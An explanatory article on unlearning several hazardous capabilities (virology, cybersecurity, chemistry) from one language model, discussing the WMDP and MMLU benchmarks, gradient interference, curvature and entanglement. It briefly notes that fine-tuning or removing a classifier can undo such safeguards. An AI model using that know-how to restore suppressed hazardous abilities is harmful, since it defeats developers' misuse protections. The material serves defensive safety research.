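# Suppressing several capabilities at once in a language model

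## What it means to suppress several abilities in one model

Capability suppression is any change that makes a language model perform worse at a chosen kind of task. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and during training it acquires abilities that nobody selected individually. Some of these abilities are unwelcome. For example, a company that sells a general assistant may not want it to help users make a virus more transmissible, break into a hospital's network or prepare a nerve agent. In this case, virology, offensive cybersecurity and chemistry are the *targets*, the capabilities that the developer wants the model to lose. A *retained task* is anything the model should still do as well as before, from answering tax questions to explaining school biology.

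The same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the example of vaccines: the knowledge needed to manufacture them overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. A developer with one model for everybody has to offer such an ability to all users or to none. Roland and colleagues would rather give different users different "capability profiles", or collections of capabilities. A virology laboratory might get a model with virology but without offensive cybersecurity, and the general public might get a model with neither. Three capabilities that can each be present or absent already give eight possible profiles.

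Suppression is one safeguard among several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse, which also includes training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do and restricting access to vetted groups. Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider complete removal of a dangerous capability the ideal, but add that it has "remained elusive technically" and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. The argument for suppression is strongest where anyone can download the model. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study of protein models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that fine-tuning can often cheaply undo protections added after training, and that users can often remove a safety classifier. Companies that keep their models on their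 own servers have also shown interest. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had experimented with selectively reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic deliberately avoided training a later model on cyber tasks.

A developer with reason to suppress virology will often have reason to suppress cybersecurity and chemistry as well. Adding a second target may make the first harder to suppress, and the total damage to retained tasks may equal or exceed the sum of the damage from suppressing each target alone.

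### How training gives and takes away abilities

Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that it uses to turn an input into a prediction. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the model's predictions match a set of examples. It is low when the model gives the actual next word a high probability. The *gradient* of the loss lists how quickly the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. One training step moves each weight a short way against its gradient to lower the loss, and a training run repeats this many times. Pretraining is the long first run on general text, and *fine-tuning* is a later, shorter run on a smaller set of examples.

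*Unlearning* is fine-tuning with part of the aim reversed. It usually needs a *forget set*, which is a sample of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which is a sample of what it should keep. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used scientific papers as the forget set for biology and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, as the forget set for cybersecurity. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set because their method worked better when the two kinds of text were clearly different. However, general encyclopedia text does little to protect knowledge of introductory virology, which is close to the target but which the developer would like to keep.

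A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a fixed weight matrix $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers can store a separate adapter for each target and combine them as needed. But anyone who has the original weights can leave a separate adapter out.

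Suppression may hide an ability or remove it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline a task, and output filters block its answers, but both only hide the ability because the weights still support it. If the ability were removed, the weights would no longer support it. A model can score low on a test in either case, and fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore an ability that unlearning seemed to have removed.

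### The objective for several targets

For a single target, Li and colleagues train the model to minimise a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. With $K$ targets the natural extension is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} L^{\text{forget}}_k(\theta) + \alpha \, L^{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each forget loss has to fall as the model gets worse at target $k$. The crudest choice is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed. Li and colleagues work instead on activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces while it processes a text. Their forget loss is the squared distance between the new model's activations on hazardous text and a deliberately displaced copy of the original model's activations. Their retain loss is the squared distance between new and original activations on harmless text, with no displacement.

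The factor $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalizes damage to the model's other abilities. If it is too small, the model deteriorates generally, and if it is too large, the targeted abilities survive. Suitable values can differ widely between models. Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 for a model with 7 billion weights and on 7 for a model with 34 billion. The plain sum treats the targets evenly only when their forget losses are similar in size, so a developer may want to give each target its own factor.

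The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so at every step $K$ forget terms and one retain term act on the same weights. Their gradients may agree or conflict, which is why targets can interfere with each other. Li and colleagues alternate between updates on biology and cybersecurity, which for small steps is nearly equivalent to adding the two terms. Developers can also suppress each target separately and merge the results, suppress the targets one after another, or, starting in pretraining, keep the abilities separate. The formula still describes the goal in those cases, although no single training run minimises it.

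### The two tests: MMLU and WMDP

Most experiments that suppress abilities in language models need one test for the abilities to keep and another for those to suppress. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is usually the test for the abilities to keep. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, professional law, college biology, virology and computer security. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject. Every question has four options, so the *chance level*, the accuracy of random guessing, is 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

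People without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert accuracy at roughly 90%. The test is old for the field but still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compares 4,272 models on 56 of the test's subjects.

Researchers use the average MMLU score over all subjects to measure general performance. They also use single subjects to test whether a model keeps abilities close to a target, such as college biology when the target is virology. Subjects can also be targets themselves. Li and colleagues provide three exercises in which a model should lose economics, law or physics and keep the rest of MMLU. They chose these fields because they are fairly distinct from the others, which makes the exercises easier than separating dangerous virology from useful biology. Economics means two high-school subjects, law means international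 and professional law, and physics covers three subjects from high school to college.

Some of the MMLU subjects that matter most here are also the least reliable. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from every subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The figure was 57% in virology, most often because the answer key was wrong, and above 20% in college chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full virology sample and 91% on its sound questions. If suppression reduced such a model to chance (25%), its score would fall 35 points on the full sample and 66 on the sound questions. Faulty questions can therefore make damage to ordinary virology knowledge look about half as bad as it is.

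WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers the targets. Its four-option questions come in three parts:

- The biology part deals with dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and ways round controls on access to pathogens.
- The cybersecurity part follows the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after getting in. About two thirds of the questions in its first version concern finding weaknesses and preparing exploits.
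- The chemistry part runs from general knowledge through procurement, synthesis and purification to deployment and the evasion of detection.

The questions written by Li and colleagues are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They deliberately cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of it, and the team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A multiple-choice test also measures only a small part of an ability such as hacking, which consists largely of carrying out actions.

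The test first had 4,157 questions, but the version in the published paper by Li and colleagues has 3,668. According to the project's notes, as mirrored by ecosyste.ms, the team removed cybersecurity questions that were too long and biology questions with too little potential for misuse. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 of the 3,668 for cybersecurity. It also reports that four open models scored between 78% and 86% in biology and between 65% and 77% in chemistry.

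WMDP covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but Li and colleagues suppressed only the first two. They doubted that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities, so they used the chemistry part only to test models after suppression.

### Three measurements and a grid

Raw falls in accuracy are hard to compare across targets. Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the experiments of Li and colleagues, started at 65.5% on the biology part of WMDP, 42.9% on cybersecurity and 44.2% on chemistry. Biology could fall by 40.5 points before reaching chance, cybersecurity by only 17.9. *Normalised suppression* corrects for this:

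$$\text{normalised suppression} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{new accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance level}}.$$

This measure of suppression is 0 when performance hasn't changed and 1 when the model does no better than guessing. A value clearly above 1 doesn't indicate more successful suppression, because a model can score well below chance only by avoiding the right answers, which requires some part of it to still distinguish them from the wrong ones.

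*Interference between targets* is, for target A, the accuracy on A after joint suppression minus the accuracy on A after suppressing only A. A positive value means that suppressing the other targets as well made the suppression of A weaker, and a negative value means that it made it stronger. *Spillover* is the fall in accuracy on A when the developer suppresses B but not A.

The third measurement concerns retained tasks. *Collateral loss* is the accuracy on such a task before suppression minus the accuracy after it. (This is unrelated to the loss that training minimises.) *Excess collateral loss* is the collateral loss after joint suppression minus the sum of the collateral losses from the single suppressions. A value of zero means that the losses are additive, and a positive value means that joint suppression reduces accuracy more than the single suppressions do in total.

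In this invented example, a developer tests one model in four states on four-option questions. Each row of the grid shows what the developer suppressed, each column shows what the test covered, and each entry is the accuracy in percent.

| Suppressed | Virology (target) | Cybersecurity (target) | Biology (retained) | Programming (retained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| Virology | 29 | 44 | 64 | 59 |
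| Cybersecurity | 63 | 27 | 69 | 54 |
| Both | 33 | 26 | 61 | 50 |

Suppressing virology alone lowers its score from 65% to 29%, a normalised suppression of 36/40, or 0.90. Suppressing it together with cybersecurity lowers the score only to 33%, a normalised suppression of 0.80, so interference on virology is +4 points. The cybersecurity score is one point lower when both are suppressed than when cybersecurity is suppressed alone, an interference of −1. Spillover is small. Suppressing only virology lowers the cybersecurity score by one point, and suppressing only cybersecurity lowers the virology score by two.

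Joint suppression lowers scores on the retained tasks by more than the two single suppressions combined. Suppressing virology alone lowers the biology score by six points, and suppressing cybersecurity alone lowers it by one. Suppressing both lowers it by nine, an excess collateral loss of two points. For programming, the separate losses are one and six points and the joint loss is ten, an excess of three. A developer who tested only the single suppressions would have expected better results from the joint model on both retained tasks and on virology.

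The idea of such a grid comes from an online forum discussion among AI safety researchers. One participant proposed taking equal numbers of textbooks and school examinations, making a model unlearn each textbook in turn, and recording its score on every examination each time. A reply suggested a simpler version using MMLU subjects, in which each subject is the target once and the others are retained tasks. Ideally, the diagonal entries would be 25% and all other entries would match the original model's scores. The reply also suggested a summary score that multiplies suppression by retention, so that ruining the whole model scores zero. Both proposals suppress one subject at a time. Measuring interference and excess collateral loss requires at least one more row, for all the targets together, which makes five rows for three targets, or eight if the developer wants every combination.

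The joint and single runs in such a grid should use the same method and comparable settings. Otherwise, the difference between them may reflect only how strongly each run suppressed its targets. Chance accuracy also limits how much excess collateral loss can be measured. If two single suppressions each take 15 points from a task that starts at 45%, their sum is 30, but the joint model can lose only 20 points before it reaches chance at 25%, so the excess is negative however severe the damage.

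Small differences in score may be noise. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points on the biology questions of WMDP and ±4 to ±5 on the much smaller chemistry part. For an MMLU subject with 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, the interval is about ±10. Comparing two models question by question narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but the four-point interference in the invented example could still disappear on a second set of questions. Another suggestion in the forum discussion was to accept an unlearning method only if every unrelated benchmark changed by less than a small margin, such as 0.1%. On a subject with 100 questions, a single changed answer would exceed that margin, because it moves the score by a full point.

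## Why suppressing one ability affects another

An ordinary language model uses the same weights for every text it processes. Changing those weights to make it worse at virology therefore also alters its predictions about chemistry, cooking and contract law. These side effects may be large or negligible, and some may be improvements. To a first approximation, they depend on how the gradients of the different losses align.

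### How the effects of one step add up

Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on target A. The simplest form of suppression, *gradient ascent*, moves the weights along this gradient to raise the loss. If $\delta$ is a small change in the weights, the loss on any task R changes by approximately $g_R \cdot \delta$. This is a dot product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. For a suppression step $\delta = s\,g_A$, where $s$ sets the step size,

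$$\Delta L_A \approx s\,(g_A \cdot g_A), \qquad \Delta L_R \approx s\,(g_A \cdot g_R).$$

The loss on A rises, because $g_A \cdot g_A$ is a sum of squares. The loss on R rises if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, falls if they point in broadly opposite directions, and stays the same if they are orthogonal (at right angles). With $K$ targets the step is $s(g_1 + \dots + g_K)$, and the effects on R add up:

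$$\Delta L_R \approx s \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \cdot g_R.$$

This example uses an invented model with three weights, a step size of 0.1, and the gradients $g_A = (3,0,1)$ for target A and $g_R = (0,0,1)$ for the retained task R. The table gives the change in each loss for two versions of target B, whose gradients differ only in the sign of the last entry.

| Gradient of B | Suppressed | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on R |
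|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 1) | A | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (0, 3, 1) | B | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| (0, 3, 1) | A and B | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| (0, 3, −1) | A | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| (0, 3, −1) | B | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| (0, 3, −1) | A and B | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

When B's gradient is (0, 3, 1), raising the third weight hurts both targets and the retained task, R. Suppressing both targets together raises the loss on A by 1.1, compared with 1.0 from suppressing A alone, but doubles the harm to R. When B's gradient is (0, 3, −1), raising the third weight hurts A and improves B, so suppressing each target partly undoes the suppression of the other. The loss on A then rises by only 0.9, and R is unharmed because the joint step leaves the third weight unchanged.

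In this example, the direction in which suppressing one target helps suppress the other also damages R. But if R did not depend on the third weight, A and B could share that weight without damaging R.

The joint effect on R is exactly the sum of the two single effects in both halves of the table. A first-order account therefore predicts no excess collateral loss, as long as the steps are the same size. Any excess must come from curvature, from changes in the gradients during training, or from how accuracy changes with loss. For example, a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test can hold steady while its loss rises a little, then drop once wrong options become more probable than the right ones.

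*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of an unlearning problem by the dot product of the forget and retain gradients. It also derives when a small step must harm the retained data. Suppose the step has a maximum length, and the developer requires at least a fraction $q$ of the largest rise in forget loss that a step of that length could produce. Harm is then unavoidable if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) exceeds $\sqrt{1-q^2}$. This threshold is 0.87 if the developer requires half the maximum rise, and 0.44 if the developer requires 90% of it. The paper considers a single forget set. With several targets, the step would have to meet a requirement like this for each one, so adding a target can only reduce the choice of harmless steps.

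### How much gradients overlap in practice

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked these dot products while making Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, unlearn facts about invented authors. Under gradient ascent, the harm to performance on retained data closely matched the forgetting in size and timing. Both began near zero and were largest between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. Overlap measured before training would therefore have been of little use for predicting the damage.

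Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to a factor in the gradient that grows as a word becomes less probable, so gradient ascent acts most strongly on words the model has already unlearned. Weighting each word according to the probability the model still gives it made the harm to retained data considerably smaller than the effect on the forget set. The harm from unlearning the same facts can therefore vary with the loss the developer chooses.

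Objectives can interfere with each other even when their measured gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) reports such interference in an unlearning run on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where the cosines between the objectives' gradients were only 0.04 to 0.08. The measurement covers mainly the last three layers, however. Wang and colleagues found the largest effects in the first third of the layers, so a low cosine near the output doesn't rule out a conflict elsewhere.

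*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) measured cosines between forget and retain gradients in image classifiers. The cosines were 0.99 or more in models from an early stage of training, and 0.43 and 0.52 in models trained for much longer, until they suddenly generalised better. The models with lower cosines generally forgot more and ended with higher accuracy on test images, though part of the difference in accuracy was there from the start. When one type of network had to forget 15% of the images in two classes by gradient ascent, its test accuracy fell by 4.1 points in the early version and by 0.3 in the later one. But accuracy on retained training images fell by 4 points in the early version and by 19 in the later one, so the evidence that lower cosines protect retained data is mixed.

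All these measurements compare a forget set with retained data, or one training objective with another. Evidence on suppressing two targets at once is rarer. *PEBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes a test of forgetting people and events together. Under one method, the score for forgetting people fell from 100 when they were the only target to 36.36 when events were also a target. The score for forgetting events fell too. This matches the pattern in the lower half of the table. Conflicting gradients could be the cause, but so could the unbalanced data, in which each event was linked to all 200 people. Retention improved in the joint run, but this is expected when a model forgets less and does not show that joint suppression was gentler. The test also targeted particular people and events rather than abilities.

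### Why orthogonal gradients do not guarantee safety

The first-order formula treats the loss as a flat slope, but real losses curve. A better approximation adds a second term:

$$\Delta L_R \approx g_R \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_R\, \delta.$$

$H_R$, the *Hessian* of the loss on R, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. When a model has already learned a task well, the gradient may be close to zero even though the loss curves steeply upwards in some directions. A step in one of those directions then raises the loss by an amount that the dot product doesn't include.

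In the invented model with $g_B = (0,3,1)$, a second retained task, Q, has the gradient $(1,1,-3)$. This is orthogonal to the gradients of both targets, so the first-order approximation predicts no harm to Q. However, the loss on Q curves along the third weight, and only that weight, with a curvature of 4. Suppressing either A or B alone moves that weight by 0.1 and raises the loss on Q by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Suppressing both moves the weight by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.08, which is twice the sum of the single effects. The extra 0.04 comes from a cross term in the two targets' gradients, $s^2\, g_A^{\top} H_Q\, g_B$. This term would be negative if suppressing the two targets moved the weight in opposite directions.

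Curvature also limits what we can infer about suppression from experiments on learning. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on one reasoning ability at a time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, raised its science score from 34.9% to 43.5% when it used science examples. The model's score on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 10%, and its mathematics score fell from 82.0% to 74.6%. Reversing the science update could easily hurt logic and mathematics too, because the curvature term is the same for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Without that term, the first-order effect of the reversal would be to suppress science and improve the other two.

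By contrast, training on science with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, left the logic score at 31% and slightly raised the mathematics score. The weight changes were over a hundred times smaller than under supervised fine-tuning and, according to Zhu and colleagues, almost orthogonal between tasks. The size of a change matters because halving its length halves its first-order effect but quarters the curvature term. Dividing the same total change into many small steps does not reduce the curvature term, which depends on how far the weights end up from where they began.

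In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the two terms by training small networks on one task and then another, and comparing the actual rise in the first task's loss with the predicted rise. The gradient term explained little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement, while the curvature term predicted the early part of the rise well. The networks had just finished training on the first task, so its gradient was probably small when training on the second began.

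The second task's updates also pointed towards steep directions far more than expected by chance, with nearly 10% of an update lying along the steepest 0.06% of directions. Peng and colleagues estimate that this alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have. The alignment appeared even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text. They argue that this happens because training leaves weight matrices responding strongly to only a few directions. The new task's gradient and the old task's steep directions both pass through these matrices, which pushes them into the same small part of the space of possible changes. If suppression works similarly, suppressing an ability could damage a retained task even when the two have little subject matter in common.

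Subject matter still affects which other abilities are damaged. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse a linear regression from which gradient ascent removes a single training example. The update shifts the prediction for each retained example in proportion to its overlap with the removed one, so the average extra squared error, compared with retraining, grows with the square of the overlap. They found a similar pattern in a handwritten-digit classifier that had to forget the digit 9. The digits that the network represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy. By analogy, suppressing virology should damage college biology more than law.

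### A theorem about retraining without the forget set

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, combine gradients and curvature in one formula. They study vision models that perform several tasks on the same image, such as identifying the object at each pixel and estimating its distance from the camera. Their forget set consists of the labels for chosen tasks on chosen images. The theorem compares the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, with a model retrained without the forget set, with weights $\theta_r$. For any retained pair of an image and a task, with loss $\ell$,

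$$\ell(\theta_r) - \ell(\theta^*) = \rho\, \nabla \ell(\theta_r)^{\top} H_r^{-1}\, \nabla L_f(\theta_r) + O(\rho^2).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, $L_f$ is the average loss on the forget set, $H_r$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the retain set, and $\rho$ is the size of the forget set divided by that of the retain set. The last term stands for effects proportional to $\rho^2$ or smaller.

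The proof starts from the original trained weights $\theta^*$, where the retain and forget gradients balance, so $\nabla L_r + \rho \nabla L_f = 0$. Without the forget set, the weights settle where the retain gradient alone is zero. The inverse Hessian $H_r^{-1}$ makes this shift large in directions where the retained loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The dot product of the shift with $\nabla \ell$ gives the change in loss, as in the first-order account.

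Huang and colleagues use "task-level interference" for harm to other tasks on the forgotten images, and "instance-level interference" for harm to the forgotten task on other images. A corollary is that both have the same leading term, summed over different examples. Both are forms of collateral loss, not the interference between targets defined earlier.

When the forget set combines several targets, $\rho \nabla L_f$ is the sum of their contributions, so the formula's leading term adds up across targets, and interactions between targets appear only in the smaller terms. The leading term sums to zero over the whole retain set because the gradient of the retained loss is zero at $\theta_r$. To this order, retraining makes some retained tasks worse and others better by the same total amount, so an overall average would not show these changes.

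The proof does not depend on images, but it assumes that the forget set is small and that the model was trained to a minimum of the loss. Developers of large language models rarely attempt to train that far. The proof also describes retraining, whereas unlearning methods usually use less computation and may do more damage.

Huang and colleagues therefore also look for the update that raises the forget loss by a given amount while raising the retained loss the least. This update is a step along $H_r^{-1} \nabla L_f$ rather than along the forget gradient. In the three-weight model, if the retained loss curves four times as steeply along the third weight as along the others, this step for suppressing A is proportional to (3, 0, 0.25) instead of (3, 0, 1).

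### Two corrections to the gradient

A full Hessian for a large model is far too big to compute because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Huang and colleagues instead use two corrections that take less computation, and apply both to a low-rank adapter that all the tasks share.

*Task-aware gradient projection* gives each task its own subspace, a limited set of directions within the adapter, and discards any part of the task's gradient that lies outside it. During training, a penalty pushes the subspaces of different tasks closer to orthogonal. Huang and colleagues prove that the dot product of two projected gradients is at most the product of the original gradients' lengths times a measure of how closely the subspaces align. If the subspaces are orthogonal, the dot product is zero.

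*Instance-level gradient orthogonalisation* removes from the forget gradient whatever part lies along the retain gradient:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{g_r \cdot g_r}\, g_r.$$

In the three-weight model, this correction changes the update direction for target A from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 0, 0) when R is the retained task. A step of 0.1 then leaves R unharmed but raises the loss on A by 0.9 instead of 1.0. In practice, the retained data fall into three groups: other tasks on the forgotten images, the forgotten task on other images, and everything else. Huang and colleagues remove the overlap with each group in turn. This guarantees orthogonality only to the last group, because a later subtraction can bring back overlap with an earlier one. The correction also leaves the curvature term in place. Peng and colleagues found that existing projection methods reduced the alignment with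 steep directions by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate it.

The experiments used two sets of photographs and five tasks, and the forget set was 10% of the training images. The main score adds up a model's relative deviations from the ideal result on retained images, forgotten images, new images and a privacy test, then averages the sum over the tasks, so lower is better. When the model had to forget the images for every task, the score with the two corrections was 22.0% on one dataset and 22.9% on the other, compared with 28.6% and 35.8% for the best competing method. When it had to forget them for only one task, the average scores were 13.4% and 18.1%, compared with 24.6% and 44.1%.

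Tests on one dataset with parts of the method removed suggest that the ability nearest to the forget set needed the most protection. In the runs where the model forgot every task, removing the projection into subspaces raised the score from 22.0% to 30.8%. Removing the constraint that protected the nearest ability, the same task on other images, raised it from 22.0% to 164.4%.

Some damage remained even with both corrections. In one test, the model had to forget only the labels that identify the object at each pixel. On the forgotten images, labeling accuracy fell from 93.4% to 75.2%, close to the 76.4% of a retrained model. On the retained images, it fell from 93.5% to 86.0%, whereas the retrained model scored 94.0%. Accuracy at estimating distance on the retained images fell by less than a percentage point.

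These results come from removing particular training images from vision models. A model retrained without a tenth of the images can still do every task, and Huang and colleagues mention removing a whole task only as another possible setting. Their experiments support the idea that separating gradients reduces collateral loss, but they did not test whether the corrections would make it possible to remove both virology and cybersecurity abilities from a language model.

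### A controlled test of entanglement

Two bodies of knowledge are *entangled* when a model uses much of the same internal structure for both. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), unlearning methods performed worse when the forget and retain sets had similar internal representations. However, the comparison used different data for different levels of similarity, so other differences between the sets could also have contributed to the result.

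In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. The target for unlearning was biology, about 3.7% of the text. For the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, they used selective gradient masking, which directs what the model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights. They did not delete those weights afterwards, because they only wanted models with different degrees of entanglement. By three measures of the distance between the models' internal representations, biology became more separate from the rest as masking covered more of training, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

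Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was Wang and colleagues' weighted gradient ascent. The second, from Li and colleagues, shifts the model's activations on the forget set. The third trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models at equal suppression, Wybitul and colleagues measured how much the loss on retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

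At that point, under both weighted gradient ascent and the method of Li and colleagues, the most separated models had suffered about a quarter as much damage to their retained abilities as the fully entangled model. Under the third method, the damage was about 1.3 times lower in the most separated models, but the error ranges overlapped, so this result alone is weak support. More separation did not always mean less damage, since under the method of Li and colleagues the model with only 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. That method did only about a hundredth as much damage as the third method, so its fourfold reduction was small in absolute terms.

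The experiment is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes part of the collateral loss from suppressing one target. But as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the masking may have changed other properties of the models, so entanglement alone may not explain the difference. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured loss on Wikipedia text, not accuracy at tasks.

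When a developer suppresses several capabilities, less entanglement between them could help or hurt. Wybitul and colleagues also tracked a group of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which no unlearning method trained on. Under weighted gradient ascent, suppressing biology raised the loss on this group about four times as much in the fully entangled model as in the most separated ones. Separation therefore clearly helps a developer who wants to keep chemistry. But if chemistry is also a target, the rise in its loss is useful, and separation would remove much of it. Separation would also weaken any conflict between two targets whose gradients oppose each other.

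Wybitul and colleagues suppressed only biology, so they could not measure interference between targets or excess collateral loss. They also did not vary how entangled two targets were with each other while holding constant their entanglement with retained knowledge. Under the first-order account, overlap between targets can help suppression, while overlap with retained tasks may increase the loss on those tasks. Separating these effects would require suppressing at least two targets, each alone and then together, across a set of models.

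## Training against all targets in one objective

The most direct way to make a model lose several capabilities is to train it against all of them in one run. The developer gathers a forget set for each target and one retain set, then adds up the losses as in the earlier formula. This produces a single set of weights, so there is nothing to combine afterwards. The drawback is that the targets share one learning rate, one retain factor and usually one stopping point, although they rarely need the same amount of training.

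### One run, step by step

Suppose the targets are virology and cybersecurity. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of forget passages and a small batch of retained text, then updates the weights using both.

The way forget passages are sampled already sets a balance between the targets. If the virology set has 9,000 passages and the cybersecurity set has 1,000, drawing batches at random from the pooled sets gives virology nine times the weight. Drawing equal numbers from each set avoids this, but repeats each cybersecurity passage nine times as often as each virology passage.

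The program can then add the forget losses or alternate between them, as Li and colleagues do. Each of their updates also includes the retain loss, so a round of $K$ targets counts it $K$ times. For small steps, this is the same as adding the forget losses and multiplying the retain factor $\alpha$ by $K$. Adding a third target to an alternating run therefore leaves the ratio of forgetting to retaining unchanged. In a plain sum with the same $\alpha$, a third target increases only the forget side, so general performance may suffer for a reason unrelated to the third subject.

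Deciding when to stop is harder. Li and colleagues tuned the number of batches, from 10 to 1,000, along with other settings. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, use an explicit rule based on *perplexity*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. They cut the target text into short fragments of random length, shuffle them, and measure the original model's perplexity on the result. Unlearning stops once the new model's perplexity on the intact text reaches that value. Whenever perplexity on held-out general text rises above its starting level, unlearning pauses and ordinary training on other text continues until the model has recovered.

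Using shuffled text to set the endpoint probably removes too much. A model that had never seen any mathematics would still follow the grammar of an article about it, and shuffling destroys the grammar too. But the rule suits joint runs because each target gets an endpoint fitted to its own text. Zhao and colleagues remove one dataset at a time, so they didn't need separate endpoints. With several targets, the program could remove a target's loss from the objective when that target reaches its endpoint and restore it if the score recovers, which can happen when the gradients of two targets oppose each other.

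Any stopping rule based on the probability of particular texts can also end training too soon. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model with 1 billion weights had to forget facts about invented authors. The probability score for one answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, yet the model still gave the correct fact in a shorter wording. According to the paper, this happens because probabilities must sum to one, so the probability removed from the original wording moves to other texts, and much of it goes to paraphrases. A developer should therefore use test questions on each target to decide when to stop, and keep a second set of questions for the final measurement.

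### Three forget losses

*Gradient ascent* minimises the average log-probability of the forget texts. For target $k$ with forget set $F_k$,

$$L_k^{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \in F_k}\left[\log p_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Adding an ordinary training loss on retained text gives the method known as *gradient difference*.

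The logarithm has no lower limit, which is a problem with one target and a bigger problem with two. Suppose the model has nearly lost virology and gives the next word in virology texts a probability of 1%. Lowering that to 0.0001% reduces the logarithm by 9.2, exactly as much as lowering the probability of the next word in cybersecurity texts from 50% to 0.005%. The two changes count equally in the sum, even though only the cybersecurity change takes away an ability the model still largely had. Gradient ascent also acts more strongly on improbable words, as described earlier, so a target that falls early continues to take up a large share of each update. The model can eventually break down altogether. In another example with invented authors, gradient ascent left a model that answered a question by repeating the word "always". All three automatic measures of remembering were zero, which would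 normally indicate complete success.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. Its loss compares the current probability of a text with the probability $p_0(y)$ under the original model:

$$L_k^{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \in F_k}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

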